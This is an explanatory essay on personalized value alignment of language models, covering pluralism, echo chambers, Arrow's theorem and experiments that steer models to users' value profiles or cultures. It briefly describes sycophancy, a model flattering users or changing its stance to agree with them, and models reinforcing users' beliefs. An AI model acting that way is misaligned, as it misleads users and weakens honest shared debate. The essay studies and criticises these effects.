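# Personalized value alignment and the fragmentation of shared moral discourse

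## What it means to fit a model to a person's values

Personalized value alignment means adapting an AI model's moral and political outputs to one user's values. A personalized chatbot would answer a question about divorce, eating meat or taxes according to the user's priorities, whereas a widely used assistant starts from the same priorities for everyone. Supporters think this is fairer to people whose values differ from those of the companies that build the models. Critics fear that each user would get advice that matches the views they already hold, and that people with different moral outlooks would stop reasoning with one another.

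The critics' fear is the opposite of an older one, that hundreds of millions of people consulting the same model will come to think alike. Writers on both sides tend to use words such as "alignment", "polarization" and "echo chamber" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on what those words mean.

### Alignment and the shared default

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers first fit the model to a huge amount of text, then adjust it to make its answers useful, honest and unlikely to do harm. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system work in line with human intentions and values, and much of it happens during this adjustment. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the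 kind they prefer.

People who compare answers often disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the method fits a model to the average preference and treats the disagreement as noise. This produces shared default values, which are the values a model shows to every user when nobody has changed its settings. A standard chatbot is a widely used assistant running on those defaults.

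OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, directs them, for example, to answer a question about whether euthanasia should be legal by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without giving a verdict. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should plainly say no. Both rules are value judgments, even the one that requires neutrality, and OpenAI concedes that neutrality may be controversial where some people see a clear wrong.

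OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's rulebook for its models with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The participants ranked candidate answers to contested prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the rulebook. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, with disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Even when overall agreement is high, the rulebook can fit many individuals poorly. OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, and suggests that later work could define several defaults for different value systems.

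### Adding the user to the formula

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, go further and shrink the unit to one person. They define personalized alignment as the adaptation of a model's outputs to an individual user, and they also put it in symbols. An ordinary model gives each possible next word, $w_t$, a probability that depends on the earlier words, $w_{<t}$:

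$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Multiplying these probabilities word by word gives the probability of a whole passage. A personalized model adds a term for the user, $U_i$:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

Suppose the text so far ends with "assisted dying should be". A standard chatbot might give the word "legal" a probability of 0.3 whoever is reading. With the user in the formula, the same word might get 0.7 for a secular libertarian and 0.05 for a devout Catholic, though both typed the same question. (The numbers are invented.)

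In practice the formulas overlap. A developer can retrain a model on one person's ratings, connect it to that person's files, or simply paste a value profile in front of the conversation. A value profile describes what a person values and how strongly, and it steers the model's answers. Once pasted in, it is part of the earlier words, which the ordinary formula already covers. A user's mention of going to Mass or to a union meeting is also part of the earlier words, so a standard chatbot can adapt to its user a little even if nobody has built a personalized product.

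Information about the user can be explicit, such as stated preferences and ratings of answers, or implicit, such as what the system infers from conversation. The two can conflict. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A model fitted to that behavior would keep supplying them, while one fitted to the student's wish to learn would offer hints. The same conflict can arise over moral questions. Someone who asks for reassurance after every quarrel may still believe, when calmer, that they ought to hear the other side. Kirk and colleagues accordingly do not claim that personalized alignment gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

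They compare personalized alignment to a bespoke suit. They treat picking the ready-made model that seems closest to one's own community as a separate case, more like buying off the rack, though they expect many of the same benefits and risks. Community-level alignment adapts one shared model to the norms of a group, so the group replaces $U_i$ in the formula. Members of a congregation, for example, would still get the same answers and could argue about them together.

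### Tone, values and facts

"Adapting to the user" covers at least three changes, which carry very different risks. If a woman whose father is dying asks a chatbot about euthanasia, the model can adapt its tone, being gentle or brisk. It can adapt the values it applies when advising her, giving more weight to her father's autonomy or to the sanctity of life. It can also adapt what it presents as true, for instance by giving her a lower figure for abuses of an existing euthanasia law if she seems to favor such laws.

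OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a similar line. Tone and style may shift in response to context alone, while truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone gives an explicit instruction. Under these rules, ChatGPT may become more casual because a user writes casually, but it should take a side on euthanasia only if asked, not because it has guessed the user's politics. The instruction may also come from a developer who builds on OpenAI's models. The 2025 rulebook lets a developer have the assistant oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the end user may not know. OpenAI says that its deployed models do not yet fully meet these targets.

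The rulebook also forbids sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or take their side. The facts in an answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance just to agree. Sycophancy and personalized value alignment can produce the same answer. But if a user deliberately asks for advice from within Catholic ethics, a model aligned to her values may give her an answer she dislikes, while a sycophantic model would avoid doing so.

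Values are hard to separate from facts because they determine which facts seem worth mentioning. An answer can therefore favor one side even if every statement in it is true. For example, if a model discussing assisted dying tells one user about unbearable pain and another about pressure on disabled patients, both users get accurate information but hear only one side of the argument.

### Three kinds of pluralism

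Fitting a model to each user is one response to moral disagreement among users. Sorensen and colleagues set out three aims a developer might adopt.

Under Overton pluralism, a model should answer a question $x$ with the whole set of reasonable answers, $W(x)$. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question about euthanasia, $W(x)$ would include the arguments from autonomy and from the sanctity of life, and the worry that vulnerable people could be pressured into it. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice presents weak positions as equal to strong ones.

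In steerable pluralism, a model adopts a chosen view on request. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a religion or a school of philosophy, the model gives an answer that follows from $a$. Ziems and colleagues treat personalization as a form of steerable pluralism in which the attribute is one user's values. Developers must decide which attributes to allow, and broad labels can lead to caricature. For example, a model told only that a user is Catholic may reproduce a stereotype of Catholics.

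Under distributional pluralism, a model should match the spread of views in a population. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses an American survey question about federal spending on education for the sake of future generations. Of the respondents, 53.8 percent called an increase a top priority, 34.0 percent an important but lesser one and 8.2 percent a lower one, while 3.9 percent opposed it. A model meets the aim if its answers fall in those proportions. Jo trained a small model on similar questions and measured the gap between its answers and the public's by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to make the two match. On questions not used in training, the average gap fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey but odd as a source of advice, because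 a person who asks once gets a single opinion, chosen effectively at random.

The exchange of moral reasons depends on how much of the argument each user sees. An Overton-pluralistic model shows opposing reasons to everyone, whereas a steerable one may show them only to people who look for them. A developer can combine the two aims. Kirk and colleagues note that adapting a model to a culture does not rule out having it represent several viewpoints, so a chatbot could advise a Catholic by Catholic values and also explain why her secular brother reasons differently.

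### Moral discourse, bubbles and echo chambers

Moral discourse is the exchange of reasons about how to live and what to require of one another. It happens only when someone offers a reason and someone who does not already accept it considers it. Moral discourse fragments when people stop exchanging moral reasons across groups, whether or not their views move apart.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two structures that can cut people off from other views. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear those views, which can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from excellent professors of aesthetics, and so learning everything about new opera but missing his country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, people may hear other views but distrust those who hold them. Members trust insiders very highly and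 outsiders very little, and the beliefs that mark someone as a member include reasons for that distrust. Nguyen's main example, from work by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners reasons to dismiss criticism before they heard it.

The remedies also differ. Hearing a missing argument can get people out of a bubble, but in an echo chamber the same argument may strengthen the group's convictions, because it comes from the people members have learned to distrust.

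People often use "bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, and Nguyen observes that Cass Sunstein and Eli Pariser's well-known work on the internet deals mainly with the omission of other views. Ziems and colleagues warn that personalized models may create "personalized echo chambers", but they describe a model that reinforces a user's beliefs without challenging them, which is closer to a bubble. A model would also have to increase its user's distrust of the other side to create an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense.

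Nguyen's account of false corroboration applies almost unchanged to personalized models. If a man believes in the Paleo diet and picks his trusted friends because they believe in it too, their agreement is almost no evidence for the diet, but it will probably make him more confident. A model fitted to a user's values agrees with the user for a similar reason. Mistaking this agreement for evidence is hard to catch in morality, which Nguyen suggests may be a "cognitive island", a domain where no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert is one. People may therefore have little except their existing beliefs by which to judge an adviser.

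### Four people and one question

To see how the worries relate, suppose four people rate how freely a society should allow assisted dying, from 1 (never) to 10 (whenever an adult asks). The two in one group give ratings of 2 and 4, and the two in the other give 6 and 8.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out people are. The total is the sum of the variance within groups, which measures the spread of people around their own group's mean, and the variance between groups, which measures the spread of the group means around the overall mean. At the start, the overall mean is 5 and the group means are 3 and 7. Everyone is 1 point from their group's mean, so the variance within groups is 1. Each group's mean is 2 points from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 4.

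| What happens | Positions | Within groups | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Homogenization | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Polarization | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Nobody moves, nobody hears the other group | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Each group agrees on its own middle | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Homogenization means that people's moral views become more alike. In the table, everyone moves halfway toward 5, as they might if all four consulted a standard chatbot with middle-of-the-scale answers. Polarization here means ideological polarization, a growing distance between groups' positions on issues. The gap between the group means grows from 4 points to 6 while disagreement within each group disappears, so polarization includes some homogenization. The bottom row shows what might happen if each group shared its own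 model. Total variance falls from 5 to 4, which a careless analyst could report as people growing more alike, although the gap between the groups is still 4 points.

The row where nobody moves has the same numbers as the starting point, yet it is the clearest case of fragmentation. Four pairs of people have one member in each group. All four pairs may be arguing at the start and none at the end, but variance doesn't measure that change. It also doesn't measure affective polarization, which is growing dislike between groups whatever their positions, and which could rise sharply while all four people keep the same positions.

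So the fear of sameness and the fear of separation are about two things that can vary independently. People's positions can converge while they stop talking to each other, for instance if all four people take their moral questions to the same chatbot instead. Positions can also stay far apart in a society that argues constantly.

### The chain behind the worry

The case against personalized value alignment depends on several claims. Kirk and colleagues sketch a short version, in which models reinforce individual biases and enough affected individuals make a polarized society. Spelled out, it runs:

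1. Models adapt to their users' values, and not just to their taste in tone.
2. Their users then hear fewer opposed moral reasons.
3. The users' views harden, or part from the views of others.
4. The public exchange of moral reasons suffers.
5. The result is worse than it would have been under shared default values.

Researchers can test whether a model adapts to its users by asking it the same question as different users and comparing the answers. The comparison cannot show what those users hear elsewhere, so evidence that a model adapts is not evidence that its users encounter fewer opposing arguments. Someone who consults a personalized chatbot instead of a mixed group of colleagues loses opposing arguments, but someone who would otherwise have asked a like-minded friend may lose none.

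The claim about hardening needs a separate explanation, because a model that simply mirrored its user would leave the person at 4 where they were. To move them to 2, the model would have to overshoot their view, supply reasons on only one side, or make them so confident that a moderate position begins to feel timid. Confidence can also rise while the position stays the same, and a survey that records only positions would miss that change.

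Finding that personalized models leave people's opinions intact or harden them would not settle whether the models harm public exchange. Exchange could suffer even if nobody's views changed, and people with very firm views are often the most eager to argue.

It is easy to forget to compare personalized models with shared defaults. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which models' outputs lean toward the perspectives of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. If a standard chatbot draws its users toward those perspectives, personalized models could seriously damage moral exchange and still be the better choice. But they could be the worse choice if a shared default at least gives opponents the same answer to argue about.

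## The proposal to fit each model to its user within limits

Researchers who favor personalized alignment usually want some rules to stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should fit models to each user, within limits that no user can change, rather than to an average of many people's preferences. She thinks a model fitted to the average serves nobody well, serves minorities worst, and imposes other people's norms on users who could choose their own.

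### Who loses from an average

When opinions form clusters, the average may match no one's view. The four people in the earlier example placed themselves at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on assisted dying. A model that minimized the sum of squared distances between its answer and theirs would answer 5, a position none of them holds. Gârbacea compares such a model to a single shoe size for all humans.

In her own numerical example, the trained model suits the majority. If 60 percent of the people who rate answers like directness and 40 percent like careful caveats, she expects the model to be direct, so only the minority loses. Her claim that the average suits nobody is more plausible over many questions. With a majority of 60 percent on each of ten unrelated questions, only about 0.6 percent of people would be in the majority every time. But moral opinions are usually related. Someone who disagrees with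 a model's defaults on abortion probably disagrees with them on divorce and religious schooling too, so the same people lose on many questions.

Gârbacea expects those people to be the ones the ratings leave out. The raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and she cites research in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but those of minority raters poorly.

She calls personalization a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and hurts nobody, because users with unusual preferences gain while the rest keep what they had. This is convincing for the length or formality of answers, which many of her examples are about. The gain she cites, 15 to 30 percent over models without personalization, comes from a general benchmark of personalized text tasks, not from moral advice. For moral advice, her claim that nobody is hurt assumes that the advice one person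 gets does not affect anyone else, which people who worry about fragmentation deny.

Gârbacea argues from autonomy that users should define their own values instead of living with a developer's. She also recognizes that personalization can weaken autonomy, which she defines to include the capacity to form, evaluate and revise preferences. A model that satisfies a person's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to revise them. On her definition, a personalized model serves autonomy only if it sometimes gives its user a reason to revise their preferences.

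### Arrow's theorem

Gârbacea supports her case with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no such rule can meet four conditions at once. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, no one person may dictate the group's ranking.

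Majority voting shows the difficulty. Ann, Ben and Cara rank three policies on assisted dying: allow it widely, allow it only for the terminally ill, or ban it.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Wide | Terminal only | Ban |
| Ben | Terminal only | Ban | Wide |
| Cara | Ban | Wide | Terminal only |

Two of the three prefer the wide law to the terminal-only law, two prefer the terminal-only law to a ban, and two prefer a ban to the wide law, so the group's preferences form a cycle. The cycle depends on Cara's unusual ranking. If everyone had a favorite point on a single scale and liked options less the further they were from it, the middle person's favorite would beat every other option.

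The reward models that developers use in training avoid the circle in another way, by giving each answer a number, since numbers always form a consistent order. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use rankings alone, and Gârbacea concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly. She offers it as a "conceptual motivation" for a weaker claim, that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. The weaker claim is right, because anyone who adds up scores has to decide, for instance, how one person's strong preference compares with two people's mild ones. But it gives personalization no special support, because a developer who fits models to individuals must still weigh many people's preferences to decide what to refuse everyone.

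### From a questionnaire to an answer

Methods of personalization differ mainly in where they put the information about the user. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe models that receive it as text in the prompt, models that receive it compressed into a list of numbers, and models with an adapter for each user, a small set of extra weights that amounts to less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. A developer can also build a personal reward model, which scores answers by one user's standards. In a simple version, the user $u$ has a list of stances, $p^u$, each between −1 (against) and 1 (for), and the system rates an answer $y$ in context $c$ on the same dimensions:

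$$R^u(y \mid c) = p^u \cdot r(y \mid c)$$

For a user with a stance of 0.8 on autonomy and −0.5 on tradition, an answer rated 0.9 for autonomy and 0.2 for tradition would score 0.62. Training or a filter on finished answers then favors high scores.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried several methods on personal dilemmas. Their value profiles use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, among them caring, tradition, achievement and dominance. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Each person reads 57 short descriptions of people and rates from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. The researchers average the ratings for each value and subtract the person's overall average. The resulting profile is a list of 19 numbers, positive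 for the values the person rates above their own average. It doesn't include opinions on specific issues such as abortion or taxes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had profiles from 959 Americans and chose 152 that differed as much as possible.

Language models wrote the 1,501 dilemmas. Each sets two values from different parts of the circle against each other and ends with a request for advice. In one, someone has won a six-month residency to make a series about street vendors. Accepting would mean leaving a sister who has newborn twins and three older neighbors who rely on this person for medication deliveries.

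Few of a person's 19 values bear on any one dilemma, so the system first selects two. A language model gives each value $v$ a relevance, $r_v$, of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's score for the value, $u_v$, and keeps the two highest products:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

In a made-up example, an ambitious user scores 1.4 for wealth, 1.3 for achievement, 1.1 for independence and 0.1 for caring. If wealth is half relevant to the residency and the other three are fully relevant, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.7, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.1. The system then steers toward achievement and independence, although the user cares most about wealth.

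Poole and Jahanbakhsh put the two values into the model in three ways. They named and defined the values in the prompt. They computed a pattern by comparing answers that expressed a value with answers that did not, and added it to the model's internal activity. They also trained an adapter for each value on pairs of such answers, and used the user's profile to choose which adapters to switch on. For an ambitious user like this one, every version with information about values recommended the residency, while a version with only the user's age, gender, party and ethnicity recommended staying home.

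### How well the fitting worked

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the fit by having a second language model rate how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. They then compared the resulting ranking of values with the user's own. In the table, a match of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A third model judged whether the reasoning supported the advice. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

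| Information and method | Match with user's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Two values in the prompt, plus altered internal activity | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Two values in the prompt, plus adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

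Demographic facts added almost nothing, which is a reason to doubt products that guess a person's values from their party or ethnicity. Selecting two values worked better than supplying all 19. The stronger methods fitted users better still, but made the responses somewhat less logical. For adapters, this loss was smaller in human readers' ratings than in the model's.

People also noticed less of a change than the table suggests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 participants to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Naming two values in the prompt raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 and did not change the ratings for the dilemma's other values. The researchers did not test the stronger methods this way. They also did not measure whether users made better decisions, because they aimed only to make the advice reflect users' priorities.

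The experiment cannot show whether personalization hides the other side's reasons, because every prompt, even the one with no information about the user, told the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences. One result suggests that it may. The prompt with two selected values also listed relevant values that the user ranks low and told the model to put them second. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that instruction, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, so some of the match came from playing down values the user ranks low.

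The fit was better for users who put caring, tolerance or tradition first than for those who put self-enhancement (power, status, achievement and wealth) first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that ordinary training has already made the model cautious and prosocial, so it expresses some values more easily than others. Their figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, are consistent with this. With two selected values in the prompt, the match rose from −0.08 to 0.26 for people who rank dominance first, and from 0.15 to 0.42 for people who rank universal concern first. The dominance group gained more but still finished lower because it had started lower, so "harder to steer" may mainly mean that the model has further to go.

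The personalized model still keeps the shared default. That would slow fragmentation somewhat, but it would do so by giving people who value power a less faithful adviser than people who value kindness.

Few requests to chatbots involve conflicts between values. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of these involved a conflict between important values. They consider the estimate conservative because such conflicts also arise later in conversations and in other kinds of tasks.

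### Benefits that are also risks

Kirk and colleagues sort the effects of personalized models into benefits and risks, for individuals and for society. One benefit to individuals is respect for their values. When researchers asked WebGPT, an earlier system, what a wedding looks like, its answer favored Western customs. A personalized model could start from the user's own culture. One benefit to society is diversity, since no developer has to choose one worldview for everyone.

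Personalization also risks reinforcing bias and increasing polarization, which weigh against these benefits. A model that learns from a user's reactions may keep offering views the user already accepts, and the user may come to overestimate how many people agree. Polarization is the same effect added up over many users.

A developer cannot simply keep the benefits and drop the risks, because both come from the model taking the user's views as given. It does this whether it starts from a user's idea of a wedding or from a user's contempt for immigrants. Kirk and colleagues do not rank the risks by probability or severity. They drew on earlier lists of AI harms and on research into social media and recommendation systems, and they include polarization largely by analogy with those systems.

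*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their work, pairs bias reinforcement with homogenization, and homogenization is easy to overlook in a personalized system. A user may become more like their own past self, more like other users whom the system treats as similar, or more like the model's defaults. If the system groups similar users, the second effect would make each group more uniform even as the groups stayed far apart, as in the earlier example where each pair settled on its own middle.

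### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues propose limiting the risks with three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier may never break a higher one. The top tier is law, which bars models from producing, for example, child abuse material or incitement to genocide, whatever the user's values. In the second tier, each developer adds its own limits. One company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only centrist positions. In the third tier, users can adjust whatever the first two leave open, which includes reading level and style and, depending on the company, may include a good deal of politics.

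Most of the effect on moral discourse therefore depends on the middle tier. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) sets out the company's current choices, grouping the rules for its models under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new passage covers how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants, so a user can influence the answers without giving an instruction.

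An earlier version was more exact about personalization. OpenAI (2025) stated that personalization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, which covers adjustable defaults. The company encouraged outside developers to follow the same rule but did not require it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new rules similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the earlier rule probably still reflects what OpenAI intends. Users can ask ChatGPT to be blunter or warmer, while a product built on the same model may adapt to its users much more.

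The developer's tier also includes the character that every user starts from. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and the company uses the document in training. Users all adjust this same model, and the experiment with value profiles suggests that traces of its original leanings will remain after they do.

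### Acceptable answers that add up badly

Limits of this kind mostly apply to one answer at a time. A reviewer can read an answer and decide whether it incites violence or misstates a fact. Fragmentation is a pattern across many answers and many people, and it could develop even if every answer stayed within the limits.

Guan and colleagues give an unintended example. To show how a generic model fails people who ask what happens after death, they present an answer that mentions both biology and various religious beliefs. Their improved answer for a scientifically minded user describes the end of brain activity and organ function, while the one for a Christian user offers comfort from scripture, including a promise of Jesus from the Gospel of John. Both answers are kind, and neither would concern a regulator. But neither user sees the part of the generic answer that covered the other's beliefs.

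The limits still do some good. A ban on incitement keeps out the material most likely to make groups hate each other, and a common standard of accuracy gives them shared facts to argue from. Two people who accept the same figures on how a euthanasia law has worked can disagree usefully about whether to keep it. Gârbacea relies on this when she answers the objection that personalization would destroy shared standards. She calls the objection a false dichotomy, because models can adapt their style and emphasis while remaining equally accurate and safe for everyone.

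Emphasis is the weak point in that reply. Gârbacea would let it vary between users because she thinks it mainly affects the user, whereas falsehoods and dangerous content affect other people. But when millions of people hear different selections of true facts, public argument is affected too. She does ask for extra safeguards on value-laden topics, chiefly transparency, user control and a way to contest what the system has inferred. These protect people whose profile is wrong, but someone whose profile is right and who likes the answers has no reason to contest anything.

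Gârbacea knows that accuracy is not enough. She accepts that personalized models could erode the common knowledge on which public debate depends, and proposes "explicit diversity constraints" as the remedy. A model would satisfy its user as far as it could while still presenting a range of views. In symbols, it would look for the answer $y$ that does the following:

$$\max_{y}\; S_i(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y) \ge d$$

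Here $S_i(y)$ is how well the answer satisfies user $i$, $D(y)$ is the diversity of the views in it, and $d$ is the minimum diversity allowed. This kind of limit suits the purpose better than one that only forbids things, because it requires the answer to include a range of views. Kirk and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that a developer might require several viewpoints on a contentious question such as whether to legalize cannabis.

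Gârbacea does not specify $D$ or $d$, however, and the remedy depends on both. Suppose one user hears only arguments for assisted dying and another only arguments against. Diversity would be perfect if it were measured across everything the developer's models produce, even though neither user has met an opposing argument. If each answer were measured separately, one might pass just by ending with a remark that some people disagree. A measure of what each person had heard over several months would capture the concern better, but the developer would have to keep a record of the moral arguments every user had read.

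It is also unclear whether users could switch the constraint off. Gârbacea wants them to be able to override what a model has learned about them, and she points out that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble. A model could learn that preference and act on it. But people who lack that preference most need the constraint, and a model that followed their preferences would drop it.

As with Overton pluralism, somebody would also have to choose which views deserve to be included, and if that choice were narrow, the model would again reflect its developer's outlook. Gârbacea would set the limits through transparent deliberation and procedures that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree. She leaves open whether all of a model's users should deliberate together or each country or congregation should do so separately.

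## The proposal to let each community set its own norms

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose letting separate communities set many of a model's norms, an option Gârbacea leaves open. Most of the group are researchers at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing than like seeing a deep truth more clearly.

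### Doubts about convergence

Leibo and colleagues reject an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, free of bias and coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. They say it underlies coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

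They treat the axiom of convergence as optional. Geometers who replaced Euclid's axiom about parallel lines got other geometries, just as consistent and suited to other surfaces, and a theory of AI safety could likewise do without convergence. They also doubt the axiom, because many moral disputes do not seem to fade as people get more education or time to think. Communities even differ over what makes an argument good. Some look to experiments, others to scripture or the judgment of elders.

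People also have trouble telling which of their values outsiders might share. The political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished a community's "thick" morality, its detailed ideas of honor, duty or piety, from a "thin" morality of abstract principles that might hold everywhere, such as preventing harm. The two look alike from inside a culture because people punish breaches of both in the same way.

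Persistent disagreement is weaker evidence against the axiom than it seems, because the axiom is about ideal conditions and every real dispute has taken place under worse ones. But designers have to build for real conditions, so they have to plan for disagreements that will last a long time, even if ideal conditions would resolve them.

One reader of the version of *Societal and technological progress* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that few people in AI safety hold the axiom. The reader argued that people's values can differ without anyone being mistaken, and that Yudkowsky's proposal applies only where those values happen to cohere. Leibo answered that conventions, norms and institutions produce people's values, and that anyone who looks for coherence does so from inside one culture. If he is right, a community's chatbot would help to produce the values it is supposed to follow.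 For example, if a parish tunes a model to its members' view of marriage, the model may partly shape that view over the following years.

### Stitches instead of shared values

On this view, conventions and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and parliaments hold a divided society together. Leibo and colleagues call them the stitches of the quilt. A rule can work even if many people dislike it. They may follow it out of self-interest or habit, or because they accept the procedure behind it, as with a judge's ruling. The state can also force them to obey, as the American federal government did when it enforced desegregation.

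For AI, the question is then whether a model's behavior suits its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that gives technical support. A single model used in every setting has to be bland enough for the strictest one.

Leibo and colleagues propose four principles. Developers should give models rich information about their setting, including local customs and social roles. Communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets. Models should keep adjusting as people approve or disapprove of what they do. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority, each with a defined role. One company could supply a base model with basic safety limits, and others could adapt it.

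That base model brings back some of the shared defaults that the proposal is meant to replace. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion asked about communities that consider an atrocity essential to their culture. Leibo and colleagues accept widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but defend these as practical protections for a plural society, not as timeless truths. A company would still decide what to forbid in every community, and Leibo and colleagues concede that even minimal limits reflect the thick morality of whoever writes them.

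They are less willing to hold communities to common facts. They think standards of evidence depend on culture as much as other norms do, so they do not assume that communities will converge on any kind of question. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that every model should meet minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that models' values may differ only within those limits. This rule is safer for moral debate because it leaves opponents the same facts to argue from.

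### Adapters for different cultures

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, offer one way to make a single system serve many cultures. They begin with what goes wrong when one set of weights has to fit groups that disagree. In their terms, the values of two groups $i$ and $j$ are "culturally sparse" when

$$(\mu_i-\mu_j)^{\top}\,\bar{\Sigma}_{ij}^{-1}\,(\mu_i-\mu_j) \gg m$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the groups' average positions, $\bar{\Sigma}_{ij}$ is the average spread within the groups, and $m$ is the number of dimensions. With one dimension, the left side is the squared gap between the averages divided by the variance within groups. For the four people in the earlier example on assisted dying, it is $4^2/1 = 16$, well above 1.

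Sun and colleagues prove that a model with a single peak, such as a bell curve, fits data like these best when it is centered on the overall mean, where it represents neither group. They call this mean collapse. Language models can produce more than one peak, so the proof is a simplified picture of the danger.

Their remedy, CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), leaves the base model unchanged and adds eight adapters. The system writes the user's profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and converts it into a list of numbers, $e_d$. A component called a router joins this list to $h$, the model's internal representation of the text, and gives each adapter a score:

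$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus e_d]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two lists end to end, and $W_r$ holds the router's learned weights. The two adapters with the highest scores then adjust the output. A question about divorce can therefore go through different adapters for a Thai Buddhist and a Swedish atheist, while people with similar profiles mostly use the same ones.

The main test used the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The model had to use a person's profile to predict which answer they chose. The distance in the table measures how far the predicted spread of answers was from the real one, so lower is better. The base model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

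| Method | Correct predictions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Profile in the prompt | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| Retraining all the weights | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| CuMA, with no separate profile input to the router | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |

CuMA still predicted 48.1 percent of answers correctly for kinds of people the researchers had left out of training. In tests with open-ended answers, a judge based on GPT-4o rated CuMA's answers above the base model's in 78.2 percent of comparisons on one dataset and 76.8 percent on another.

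Giving the router the profile added about 3.6 points, a small part of the total improvement. Even the best version predicted about half the answers incorrectly. A Thai Buddhist who disagrees with most people with his profile would get a model fitted to their views.

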